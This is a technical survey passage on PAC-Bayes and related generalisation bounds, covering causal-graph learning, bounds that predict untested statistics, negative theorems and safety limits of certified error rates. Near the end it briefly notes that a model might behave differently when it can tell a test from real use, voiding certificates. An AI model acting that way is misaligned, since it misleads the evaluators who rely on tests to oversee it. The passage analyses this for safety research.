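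With three or more variables, the data can rule out some graphs. If study time affects the homework grade, which in turn affects the exam mark, then knowing study time doesn't help predict the exam mark once the homework grade is known. The same holds if both arrows are reversed, or if the homework grade affects the other two. It doesn't hold if study time and the exam mark both affect the homework grade, a pattern called a *v-structure*. Two DAGs that imply the same conditional independences are called *Markov equivalent*. *Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, 2024) gives Verma and Pearl's general rule that two DAGs are Markov equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures.

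Extra assumptions can let us choose between the two graphs. If we know that the noise has the same variance in both equations, only the first homework graph is possible, because the reversed graph has noise variances of 2 and 1/2.

### CASTLE: graph learning as an aid to prediction

*CASTLE* (Kyono, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2020) trains a network to predict a target variable and, as a secondary task, to learn a causal graph. For d variables, including the target, the network has d sub-networks with shared hidden layers. Sub-network j predicts variable j from all the others, and its input weights for variable j are fixed at zero so that it can't copy the value it has to predict.

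Training minimises the squared error on the target plus a multiple of three further terms: the total squared error over all d variables (the *reconstruction loss*), the sum of the absolute input weights, and a penalty for cycles. The sum of absolute weights pushes most input weights towards zero, which keeps the graph sparse.

To define the cycle penalty, let M be a d × d matrix whose entry M_kj is the overall size of the weights that carry variable k into sub-network j. Let A be the matrix of squared entries. The penalty is

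cyc = (Tr exp(A) − d)², where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

and Tr adds up the diagonal. The diagonal of Aᵏ adds up the products of the entries around every closed loop of k arrows. The identity matrix I contributes d, so the penalty is zero exactly when there are no loops. With two variables that influence each other with strength 1, Tr exp(A) is e + 1/e ≈ 3.09 and the penalty is 1.18. Removing either arrow brings it to zero. Because the penalty is a smooth function of the weights, ordinary gradient descent can learn the graph without searching through a list of DAGs.

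### The penalty as a prior, and the bound

Kyono and colleagues derive a bound on the reconstruction loss by treating the cycle penalty as part of a KL divergence. Their prior and posterior over the weights are Gaussians with equal variance, the prior centred at zero and the posterior at the trained weights. They add a Gaussian variable z with variance 1. Its mean under the posterior is the trained network's value of Tr exp(A), and its mean under the prior is d, the value of Tr exp(A) for a graph without cycles. This variable adds cyc/2 to the KL divergence.

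The theorem assumes independent examples, inputs of limited length, weight matrices with limited spectral norms, and a sub-Gaussian loss with parameter s. Write r(w) and R(w) for the reconstruction loss on the sample and on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all weights w at once,

R(w) ≤ 4r(w) + (1/n) [cyc(w) + C₁V(w) + ln(8/δ)] + s² + 6γ.

Here V(w) measures the size of the weights, γ limits the average squared change in the output caused by the noise, and C₁ grows with the number of variables and layers and with 1/γ². The paper's main text gives the additive constant as C₃ without defining it, and the value s² + 6γ comes from the appendix. The proof in the appendix also ends with 2/n where the theorem has 1/n.

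The factor of 4 comes from removing the noise, with an argument like the one for margins. The proof compares the fixed network with its noisy version on new data and again on the sample, and each comparison doubles the loss. On a data set of wine ratings, CASTLE's test error for the target was 0.708, and four times 0.708 is about 2.8, while always predicting the average gives an error of about 1. The bound covers all the variables together, but if the others are as hard to predict as the target, the first term alone makes it vacuous.

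The additive constant is a worse problem, because it doesn't shrink as n grows. Suppose each variable has mean 0 and variance 1, as in the experiments. A network that always outputs zero then predicts every variable by its mean, and its average reconstruction loss is d. The prior is centred on this network, so the sub-Gaussian assumption must hold for it. If the variables are roughly Gaussian, the network's loss has a variance of at least 2d, and s² can't be smaller than that variance. The bound is therefore above 2d for any amount of data, which is more than twice the zero network's average loss. Kyono and colleagues report no numerical value for their bound.

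The theorem also doesn't explain why avoiding cycles should help. Kyono and colleagues argue that reducing the cycle penalty improves generalisation because it lowers their bound, but the penalty is in the bound only because they added a variable, z, that the proof doesn't need. Once the weights are given, the network doesn't use z. If we drop z from both the prior and the posterior, the rest of the proof still works and gives the same bound without the penalty, even for a network full of cycles.

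A low reconstruction loss also does not mean that the graph is right. Kyono and colleagues say that the aims of DAG discovery are "beyond the scope of our analysis". In their example, one of the target's effects determines the target exactly. CASTLE would then favour predicting the target from that effect, and the learned arrow would point the wrong way.

### What the prediction experiments found

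The experiments support the method better than the theorem does. Kyono and colleagues compared CASTLE with standard ways of reducing overfitting, such as dropout, weight penalties and adding noise to the inputs. On data simulated from a ten-variable graph, with 500 training examples, CASTLE's squared error was 0.77 and the other methods' errors were between 0.79 and 0.83. With 5,000 examples, CASTLE's error was 0.68 and the others' were between 0.69 and 0.73.

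CASTLE had the best average score on 13 of 14 real data sets. The exception was a set of hotel ratings from Las Vegas, where adding input noise did very slightly better. Some of the wins are too small to mean much, such as an error of 0.318 against 0.319 where the standard deviations are above 0.02. Others are large, such as on student performance, where CASTLE's error was 0.200 and the next best was 0.228.

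Kyono and colleagues also removed one term at a time on 12 of the data sets. Removing the cycle penalty hurt performance on all 12, and the error on the student performance data set rose from 0.200 to 0.338. Removing the sparsity term hurt performance more on most of them. So discouraging cycles seems to help prediction, for reasons the bound doesn't capture.

### The cost of a distribution over graphs

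Deleu argues for keeping a distribution over graphs because several graphs may explain the data equally well, and acting on the wrong one can be dangerous. This distribution can serve as the PAC-Bayes posterior Q, and we can compute its complexity penalty in the bound.

There are 25 DAGs on three labelled variables and about 4.18 × 10¹⁸ on ten. If the prior is uniform, a posterior concentrated on one graph has a KL divergence of ln(4.18 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 42.9, and no posterior costs more. One spread evenly over 1,000 graphs costs 36.0. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the square-root penalty is at most

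√( (42.9 + ln(2√1,000/0.05)) / 2,000 ) = √( (42.9 + 7.1) / 2,000 ) ≈ 0.16.

This is surprisingly small for so many graphs, but the logarithm of the number of DAGs grows roughly with the square of the number of variables. For 100 variables, it is over 3,700, and the penalty at n = 1,000 is above 1.

One way to reduce the penalty is to use a prior that favours sparse graphs. For a graph with 100 variables and 100 arrows, specifying the number of arrows, the connected pairs and the directions takes about 568 nats. The penalty is then 0.54 with 1,000 examples and 0.17 with 10,000.

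Another option is to build the prior around an expert's graph. If the learned graph on ten variables differs from the expert's in 3 of the 45 pairs, a code that lists only the changes has a length of about 15.5 nats instead of 42.9. *A Causal Energy Prior for Learning Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) develops a more flexible prior of this kind. Normalizing it requires summing its weights over all DAGs, which is infeasible when there are many variables. A PAC-Bayes bound remains valid if an upper limit replaces the sum, because this can only overstate the KL divergence. The paper's proposed limits held in all 360 cases checked by listing every DAG on three to seven variables.

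### Why a penalty of 0.16 is not yet a guarantee

A graph can make predictions only once its equations have numerical parameters, and these parameters also add to the KL divergence. In a linear model with 15 arrows, rounding each coefficient to one of 256 values fixed in advance adds 15 × 8 × ln 2 ≈ 83. This raises the penalty for ten variables from 0.16 to 0.26.

The penalty also assumes a loss between 0 and 1, so one has to cap the squared error or log loss, or assume that large losses are rare.

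Even with both repairs, the bound would cover only prediction. The two homework graphs have the same log loss on every student, so the bound is the same whether the posterior puts all its weight on the right graph or the wrong one.

The closest published result is in *Learning Latent Graph Geometry via Fixed-Point Schrödinger-Type Activation* (Pasechnyuk-Vilensky and Takáč, 2025), which studies networks whose layers contain a learned graph. It states a PAC-Bayes bound with a prior that favours sparse causal graphs. The proof puts all the posterior's weight on one setting of the continuous parameters and treats their contribution to the KL divergence as a constant. Under the paper's uniform prior that contribution is infinite, so the proof needs to either add noise to the parameters or round them. The simplified form of the bound also applies only if the learner has found the true graph, up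 to Markov equivalence.

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published certificate for how close a learned distribution over graphs is to the true graph. The flow-network certificates in the previous section only measure how well a sampler matches a given reward. Certifying closeness to the true graph is difficult mainly because a data set contains many examples of the variables but none of the graph, so there is no empirical risk to compute.

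### Learners trained on simulated data sets

A simulator gets around this obstacle. It draws a random DAG and its equations, then generates a data set from them. Repeating this produces many data sets with known graphs, from which a network can learn to map a data set directly to a distribution over graphs. That distribution is the learner's output, whereas Q is a distribution over the network's weights.

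*Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning* (Lorch, Sussex and colleagues, 2022) trains such a network, AVICI, to return a separate probability for each possible arrow, using the log loss on the true graph. If the output were unrestricted, the network would minimize the average loss by returning the Bayesian posterior, with the simulator's mix of graphs and equations as the prior.

Separate probabilities for each arrow can't represent dependence between arrows. If X → Y and Y → X are equally likely and one of them must be present, the best AVICI can do is assign each a probability of 50%. Sampling them independently then produces both arrows a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Bayesian Causal Discovery* (Dhir, Ashman and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by first sampling an ordering of the variables, then sampling only arrows that agree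 with it. Every sampled graph is therefore acyclic, and in this example every sample can have exactly one arrow.

No published PAC-Bayes bound appears to cover these learners, but we can derive one from the general theorem by **treating each simulated data set, together with its graph, as one example**. As the loss, we use the Brier loss averaged over all d(d − 1) possible arrows, which lies between 0 and 1. If we fix a prior P over the learner's weights before simulating the training data, and the simulated data sets are independent, the binary-kl bound applies with n as the number of data sets.

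Each data set counts as one example, regardless of its number of rows. The risk R(Q) is the average loss on a new data set from the same simulator. Unlike the risk in the earlier bounds, it measures whether the causal graph's arrows are right.

A certificate should be compared with the loss of a forecast that ignores the data. If graphs on ten variables have 15 of the 90 possible arrows, a forecast of 1/6 for every arrow has a loss of 0.139, so only a certificate below 0.139 would show that the learner had found anything. The lowest achievable loss is usually above zero, because some graphs are equivalent and data sets are finite. This minimum is generally unknown, so a certificate doesn't show how close the learner is to the exact posterior.

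A held-out bound is much easier to get. One can simulate 10,000 new data sets after training, and the simple version of the bound then adds only 0.012 to the measured loss at δ = 0.05. The PAC-Bayes version would be worth computing only if labelled data sets were scarce, for instance because they came from real systems with experimentally established graphs.

Both bounds assume that the data set of interest is another draw from the simulator. For real data, this requires the simulator to have the right mix of graphs, equations, noise and sample sizes. The guarantee is also an average over that mix, so a learner could still fail on every dense graph if the simulator rarely produces them.

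To test what happens when the assumption fails, Lorch and colleagues trained AVICI on two families of random graphs with Gaussian noise, then ran it on other families, with different equations and with noise whose spread depended on the parents. They report that it remained robust, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing in such cases. An earlier section allowed for a change in the data by adding the total variation distance to the risk. One can nearly always tell from a data set with 1,000 rows whether its noise is Gaussian or has much heavier tails, so this distance would be close to 1.

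### Predicting the results of tests not yet run

Janzing, Faller and Vankadara (2023), in *Reinterpreting causal discovery as the task of predicting unobserved joint statistics*, use a causal graph to predict the results of statistical tests, such as whether two variables are independent given a third, instead of trying to find the true graph. Each example is a set of variables, and its label is the test result. A graph learned from some of the tests predicts the results of the others, so researchers can check it without an experiment.

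Under this standard, the true graph may not be the best one. If one variable influences two others so weakly that the tests don't detect it, a graph without those arrows predicts the test results better.

Janzing and colleagues bound the error on new tests with VC theory. For *polytrees*, graphs in which at most one path connects any two variables, the VC dimension h is at most d(log₂ d + 1). With k randomly chosen tests and δ as the permitted probability of failure, the gap is at most

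2√( (h(ln(2k/h) + 1) + ln(9/δ)) / k ).

They estimate that the bound becomes useful at around 50 variables, but the formula gives a less favourable result. Fifty variables allow 58,800 tests of two variables given a third, and even with k = 58,800 and δ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.39.

The union bound is much tighter here. Janzing and colleagues get their limit on h by counting graphs, and the same count can be used in the bound for M models that a uniform prior gives. Polytrees on 50 variables allow at most 50⁴⁸ × 2⁵⁰ sets of predictions, a number whose logarithm is 222. A penalty of 0.1 then requires about 11,200 tests, or 19% of the total. So their estimate of 50 variables is reasonable, though their own bound doesn't support it.

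The theorem requires the tested sets of variables to be chosen at random. In practice, they are whichever sets happened to be measured together, and Janzing and colleagues admit they have no formal answer to this objection. In one of their experiments, a standard algorithm chose its tests one after another instead of at random. The error on the tests it used was still close to the error on all tests, and the gap was smaller for larger graphs, where the algorithm ran more tests.

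### How fast a posterior settles on the true graph

Statisticians have a different kind of result that does concern the true graph. *Bayesian causal discovery* (Lungu, Shaska and colleagues, 2025) studies linear structural equations with Gaussian noise that has the same known variance in every equation. This is the assumption that determined the direction of the homework arrow. With a uniform prior on DAGs and Gaussian priors on the coefficients, the paper analyzes how quickly the posterior probability of the true graph approaches 1.

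How fast the probability of error shrinks depends on whether the true graph has room for another arrow. If every pair of variables is connected, any other graph fits worse by a fixed amount per example, and the probability of error shrinks exponentially with the number of examples n. If an arrow can be added, the larger graph fits just as well with a coefficient near zero. Bayes' rule penalises the extra coefficient by only about ½ ln n, so the odds on the larger graph fall no faster than 1/√n, up to a constant, and making them ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data.

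Sparse graphs have many such competitors. A graph with ten variables and 15 arrows has 30 unconnected pairs, and an arrow can join any of them without creating a cycle. Lungu and colleagues illustrated the difference between dense and sparse graphs with three variables, using 50,000 observations for a fully connected graph and 15 million for a graph with a single arrow.

With every nonzero coefficient fixed at 1, the error shrank exponentially for all graphs, because a tiny coefficient could no longer make an extra arrow hard to detect.

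These rates describe what happens as n grows under assumptions that the analyst has to take on trust, so they give no number for a particular data set. *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* (2026) has a similar result for larger graphs, but it covers only which pairs of variables are connected, not the directions of the arrows. The posterior probability that more than a fraction √(ln d/n) of the pairs are wrong goes to zero. With d = 100 variables and n = 10,000 examples, this fraction allows 106 wrong pairs out of 4,950. If the true graph has 100 arrows, a graph with no arrows is within that limit.

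## When a bound is informative

A valid guarantee can be almost worthless, like the one above that a graph with no arrows would satisfy. Researchers judge bounds by at least three standards:

- A bound is *non-vacuous* if it beats what one could achieve without data. The 96.5% certificate for ImageNet passes, because guessing has an error rate of 99.9%.
- A bound is *tight* if it is close to the true error. The certificates for safety judges on BeaverTails were within two percentage points of the test errors.
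- A bound is *predictive* if it is lower for models that generalise better. The LLaMA2 certificates fail here, because the largest model predicts text best and has the worst bound.

These standards are largely independent. A bound equal to 1,000 times the true error would rank models perfectly but be vacuous for any model with an error above 0.1%.

### Do bounds predict which models generalise better?

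*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared over 40 complexity measures by training more than 10,000 convolutional networks. Some measures came from generalisation bounds and others from earlier experiments. The main test used CIFAR-10 and 2,187 combinations of seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Training stopped when the log loss reached 0.01, so that differences in training loss could not explain differences in generalisation.

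For every pair of networks, they checked whether the one with the higher measure also had the larger generalisation gap. They then computed Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A measure can get a good τ by tracking a single setting. For example, one that tracked only depth would score 0.362. They therefore also computed τ among networks that differ in only one setting, and averaged the results over all seven settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this average.

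| Measure | τ, all pairs | Average over single settings |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| PAC-Bayes, scaled to each weight | 0.365 | 0.315 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |

The plain PAC-Bayes measure uses the ratio of the size of the weights to the largest noise level that keeps the training error at or below 10%. This ratio determines the KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same noise level when the prior is centred at zero. The sharpness measures replace random noise with the most harmful change to the weights. The PAC-Bayes measure's τ of 0.293 means it put about 65% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The spectral-norm bound put about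 77% in the wrong order.

Using distance from initialisation can tighten a bound without making it better at predicting which networks generalise well. Centring the prior at the initial weights accounted for most of the improvement in Pitas's MNIST bounds. But among these networks, those that ended further from their initial weights tended to generalise better, partly because more dropout moved the weights further while usually reducing the generalisation gap.

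Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected that averages hide failures (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020). They compared 24 measures on 1.6 million pairs of networks, grouped by a single change such as going from three layers to four. They discarded changes whose effect was too small to distinguish from noise, which left only 328 of the 4,000 changes in width. Each measure predicted the wrong direction every time for at least one change.

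Judging a measure by a single failure is harsh when there are so many comparisons, and the detailed results are better. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. Some PAC-Bayes measures also correctly predicted the effect of a large fraction of the changes in depth and width. One of them worked well for the change from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five, and almost all its depth failures were on CIFAR-10. A theory with a known range of validity would still be useful, but nobody had predicted this range in advance.

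Zhang and Louis found a different weakness in 2025. They trained a 50-layer network on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 and computed the plain PAC-Bayes measure on each. Its values were nearly the same on all three data sets, although the test errors differed greatly. In their standard set-ups, such measures also changed little when labels were wrong. In the 2017 experiment, by contrast, random labels raised the KL divergence about fortyfold, but Dziugaite and Roy searched for the best posterior in each case. The comparison studies use quick formulas instead, so their results do not directly apply to optimised certificates.

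Zhang and Louis prove that, for networks with normalisation layers, two training schedules can produce the same function at every step while the weights grow much larger under one of them. Any measure based on the size of the weights then differs by orders of magnitude between the two schedules, even though the predictions are the same.

They had more success with a bound on functions instead of weights. Let P₀ be the probability that randomly drawn weights give a network with no training errors. If Q is the prior restricted to such networks, its KL divergence is ln(1/P₀), and the binary-kl certificate is

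1 − exp(−(ln(1/P₀) + ln(2√n/δ))/n).

If random weights fit a set of two-class labels no more often than coin tosses would, P₀ is 2^(−n) and the certificate is just above 50%. Labels that the architecture fits easily have a larger P₀ and a lower certificate. In the experiments on two-class versions of the data sets, a bound of this type was close to the test errors, ranked the data sets correctly and rose steadily with the share of wrong labels.

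Zhang and Louis estimated P₀ with a Gaussian process, a model that approximates extremely wide networks. The estimate doesn't depend on the optimiser or learning rate, so the bound can predict the effects of changing the data but not of changing how the network is trained. The bound also covers a random predictor instead of the trained network.

### Why no bound can be tight for every data source

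In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. Suppose a model class can label d inputs in every possible way, the learner sees n of them, with n at most d/2, and each of the 2^d labellings is equally likely to be the true one.

Consider two learners that each see n labelled examples drawn from d possible inputs. The first returns an arbitrary labelling that fits the sample. It is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, so its average error is at least (d − n)/2d. The second returns one fixed labelling whenever it fits the sample, and this labelling happens to be the true one, so its error is 0. A bound that uses only the sample and the returned model has the same value in both cases, so it must differ from the true error by at least (d − n)/4d in one of them. With n = d/2, that is 12.5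 percentage points.

Taking the learning algorithm into account also has limits, as Gastpar and colleagues show using parity functions, which indicate whether a chosen subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs. A learner that favours some parities therefore has no errors if the true function is one of them and a 50% error rate otherwise, and a small sample often fits both possibilities. If such a learner is deterministic and has at least six examples, but no more examples than input bits, any estimate of its error is off by at least 25 percentage points at least 32% of the time on some data source.

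These theorems concern bounds that must be tight for every data source. They do not prevent a bound from being tight on photographs or text, and they do not apply to a held-out bound, which uses extra labelled data. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that others may interpret the results differently. They recommend that anyone proposing a bound specify which data sources or algorithms it should be tight for. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the prior specifies this, because the bound can be tight only if the data favour models to which the prior gave enough weight.

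### Four conditions for a useful certificate

**The KL divergence must be small compared with the number of training examples, n.** With no training errors and a large sample, the bound on the error rate is roughly 1 − exp(−KL/n). This is 9.5% when the divergence is a tenth of n and 63% when it equals n. The network that Dziugaite and Roy trained on random labels had a divergence of 3.7 times n.

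**The prior must be independent of the sample.** This condition is easy to break with a pre-trained base model. Suppose a base model has already seen the questions and answers of a 10,000-problem benchmark. It gets 5% of them wrong but would get 40% of new problems wrong. A developer adds a 100-bit adapter that changes very little, treats the base model as part of the prior, and certifies an error rate of at most 8.2% with δ = 0.05. The guarantee is false even though the arithmetic is right, because the 100 bits don't include what the base model memorised.

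A held-out bound fails in the same way if the base model's training text included the held-out problems. The best protection is to use problems written after the base model's training ended. If the developer has not disclosed the training text, outsiders can't rule out that it contains older problems.

Smaller leaks are also common, as when a designer chooses an architecture because it did well on the same data set in earlier work. A bound can account for a choice from a list fixed in advance, but nobody keeps such a list for choices made by a whole research community.

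**The examples must be independent.** Suppose the 10,000 problems come from only 500 templates with different numbers filled in, and a model solves either all or none of the problems from each template. The sample then contains 500 independent examples. Even if the adapter and base model are free of leakage, the correct certificate is about 26% instead of 8.2%. Near-copies of web pages cause the same problem for language models.

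**New cases must come from the same source as the sample.** Suppose a model gets every question in some unusual category wrong and everything else right. If 1% of the sample falls into this category, a certificate of 2% may be valid, but if users later ask such questions 30% of the time, the error rate will be 30%.

### What the negative theorems rule out

Even when all four conditions on the data and prior can be met, some mathematical results limit what the bounds can prove. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, first trained five-layer networks on MNIST samples of different sizes n, updating the weights after every image. The test error fell roughly like n^(−0.43), but two well-known norm-based bounds, including the PAC-Bayes margin bound of Neyshabur and colleagues, grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates,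 ten times as much data would reduce the error by a factor of 2.7 and increase the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

They then constructed a problem where a family of proofs must fail. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine the label, and D noise coordinates, where D is much larger than n. The noise is Gaussian with an average squared length of 32. A linear classifier takes one training step, which adds up the examples, each with the sign of its label. Its score for a label is positive if it predicts that label correctly.

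- On a new example, the signal contributes 4 to the score. The noise contributes about 0, give or take 32√(n/D), which is about 1 if D = 1,000n. Fewer than one new example in 10,000 is misclassified.
- On a training example, the classifier has also absorbed that example's own noise, so the score is about 4 + 32 = 36.
- If we reverse the noise in a training example and keep its label, the score is about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets it wrong.

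A sample with all its noise reversed is as likely as the original. *Uniform convergence* proofs bound the difference between risk and empirical risk for every model in some set, on all but a fraction δ of samples. If δ is at most 1/4, the remaining samples must include some sample and its reversed version. The classifier trained on the original sample has almost no risk but misclassifies every example in the reversed one, so the bound must be close to 1. This is true even if the set contains only classifiers that training produces, all of which have very low risk.

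Nagarajan and Kolter argue that PAC-Bayes bounds have the same problem. A calculation supports this for the most natural choice of distributions, a Gaussian posterior with standard deviation σ centred on the learned weights and a prior with the same noise centred at zero. The noise weights alone contribute about 16n/σ² to the KL divergence. With σ = 0.5, the random predictor is wrong on only about 9% of new examples, but the divergence is 64n. Increasing σ reduces the divergence but makes the predictions much less accurate, and no value of σ brings the certified error below 50%.

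The theorem does not rule out a useful bound for a slightly different predictor. Suppose we keep the learned signal weights but redraw the noise weights from their distribution across training sets. This distribution can serve as both prior and posterior for the noise weights, so they add nothing to the divergence. Scores on training and new examples are both about 4, and the bound is small when n is large. The original classifier has the same average risk, because its noise weights are equally unrelated to a new example.

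Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, develop this idea into a general method. They choose a surrogate for the trained model, bound the surrogate's generalisation gap by uniform convergence, and bound the differences between the surrogate and the original by other means. They apply the method to an example close to the one above and to linear regression with more features than observations, where the surrogate is trained on labels without noise. No one has noise-free labels in practice, so the regression analysis explains why the model generalises but cannot certify that it does. The method shows that uniform convergence can help explain why a model generalises even when it fails for the model itself.

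*A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), by Roi Livni and Shay Moran, studies the easy task of finding a threshold on a line, like the pass mark in the exam problem. The VC dimension is 1, so a small sample is enough. Yet the paper proves that for any learner that succeeds at this task, there is a data source that makes the KL divergence arbitrarily large.

The reason is simple for a prior fixed in advance. If we divide the line into k narrow ranges, at least one has a prior weight of 1/k or less. Suppose every student's grade falls in that range, with the pass mark in the middle, so that half pass. Any threshold outside the range is wrong about half the students. A posterior with a risk below 25% must therefore put at least half its weight inside the range, so the divergence is at least about ½ ln(k/4), which grows without limit as k grows. Livni and Moran's theorem is much stronger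 because it also covers priors chosen with full knowledge of the data source.

The theorem requires extremely fine distinctions between thresholds. If a computer stores thresholds as 64-bit numbers, a uniform prior limits the divergence to 44.4, and 10,000 examples without an error give an error bound of 0.53%. The theorem also does not cover priors learned from part of the sample. A threshold learned from the first half can serve as both prior and posterior, which makes the divergence zero. The second half then provides the bound.

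Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) also compared PAC-Bayes bounds with held-out bounds, on simple one-dimensional tasks with only about 30 examples. They looked for the best prior and the best form of bound. Their PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with the common form of held-out bound, but the sharpest held-out bounds gave better guarantees.

For a predictor with one error on 30 examples, δ = 0.05 and a divergence of zero, the binary-kl certificate is 25.1%. Without the ln(2√n) term, it would be 17.7%. An exact binomial calculation on 30 held-out examples gives 14.9%. These differences almost vanish with tens of thousands of examples. The result does not exclude better PAC-Bayes bounds outside the family that Foong and colleagues studied.

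### Do these bounds explain deep learning?

Wilson argues that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." On this view, it was a mistake to judge a model by how many functions it can represent, because generalization depends on which of those functions the model is biased toward.

Wilson's simplest example is a polynomial of degree 150, trained with a penalty on the coefficient of x^j that grows with j. It can fit pure noise perfectly, but when the data lie near a simple curve, it recovers that curve. VC theory accounts only for the polynomial's ability to fit noise, while a PAC-Bayes prior that favours small high-order coefficients also accounts for its bias towards simple curves. Wilson makes the same point with a Gaussian process that fits CIFAR-10 perfectly even after some labels have been altered. Its marginal likelihood, which corresponds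 to a PAC-Bayes bound, gets worse as the number of altered labels rises.

Wilson also thinks that the training algorithm matters less than many researchers believe. He cites experiments in which people drew random weights until they found a network with low training loss, and these networks generalised about as well as trained ones. If so, networks that generalise well must occupy much more of weight space than networks that fit the same data but generalise poorly. A prior can express this kind of fact, and the probability P₀ above measures something closely related.

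Although Zhang and Louis are among the critics, they agree with more of this than their paper's title suggests. They mainly criticize bounds computed from the trained weights, and the bound that did best in their tests is also a PAC-Bayes bound. As with compression bounds, they deny that a tight bound implies a correct explanation. Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, but the CIFAR-10 results described earlier do not support this.

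The remaining disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Wilson is right that the success of large networks does not contradict established theory, and that PAC-Bayes bounds can distinguish real labels from random ones. But, as Picard-Weibel and colleagues showed, a bound does not explain why the prior favours accurate models. For real photographs and text, the answer depends on architectures, training and the world. Wilson offers evidence on this and calls the tendency of larger models towards simple solutions "a fascinating open question".

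Some AI alignment researchers make a more modest case for the bounds. A correct explanation of why neural networks generalise ought to yield a non-trivial bound, so computing one tests the explanation. Others have hoped for guarantees where held-out data don't help, such as when the data are a single long history that cannot be split into independent examples. The standard PAC-Bayes bounds don't apply there either, unless one adds an assumption about how the examples depend on each other or how fast the source changes. The first argument seems to me a sound reason to study the bounds, though an explanation would also have to pass tests on new architectures and data, beyond yielding one good bound.

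### Average error and rare failures

For safety, the main limitation is that a bound controls an average. Suppose that a model makes no errors on 10,000 examples, the KL divergence is zero and δ = 0.05. The binary-kl certificate is

1 − exp(−ln(2√10,000/0.05)/10,000) ≈ 0.083%.

A bound of 0.083% still allows one failure in about 1,200 uses, or 830 a day for a system that handles a million requests daily. If only catastrophic failures count as errors and none of the 10,000 examples contains one, the bound is the same.

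A better proof could improve this only a little. A model that fails 0.03% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 10,000 independent tests without a failure, so no method can certify a lower rate from that many tests with 95% confidence unless it makes further assumptions. To certify a failure rate of one in a million, a held-out bound needs about 3 million tests without a failure. The binary-kl bound needs 11.8 million if the divergence is zero and 113 million if it is 100.

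These figures also assume that dangerous situations are as common in the tests as in use. Attackers look for inputs that cause failures, and a model might behave differently when it can tell a test from real use. In both cases, the tests and real uses come from different distributions, so the certificate doesn't apply.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, aims for a different kind of quantitative guarantee, a bound on the probability that a particular action would cause harm, computed before an AI system takes it. The method starts with a prior over theories of how the world works and updates it by Bayes' rule. If the prior includes the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the posterior weight of that theory never falls below δ times its prior weight. A cautious system can therefore use the highest probability of harm under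 any theory that meets this threshold.

Suppose the true theory has a prior weight of 0.01 and δ is 0.05. The system then has to consider every theory with a posterior weight of at least 0.0005. If one of them gives an action a 20% chance of causing harm, the bound for that action is 20%, even if the leading theory considers the action safe. The bound can reflect a danger that has never appeared in the data, as long as some plausible theory predicts it.

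Bengio's guarantee needs a much stronger assumption than a PAC-Bayes certificate, which remains valid even when the prior is badly wrong. The true theory must be among those considered, with a known lower limit on its prior weight. The guarantee also requires searching all plausible theories for the most alarming one, which nobody knows how to do reliably for the real world.
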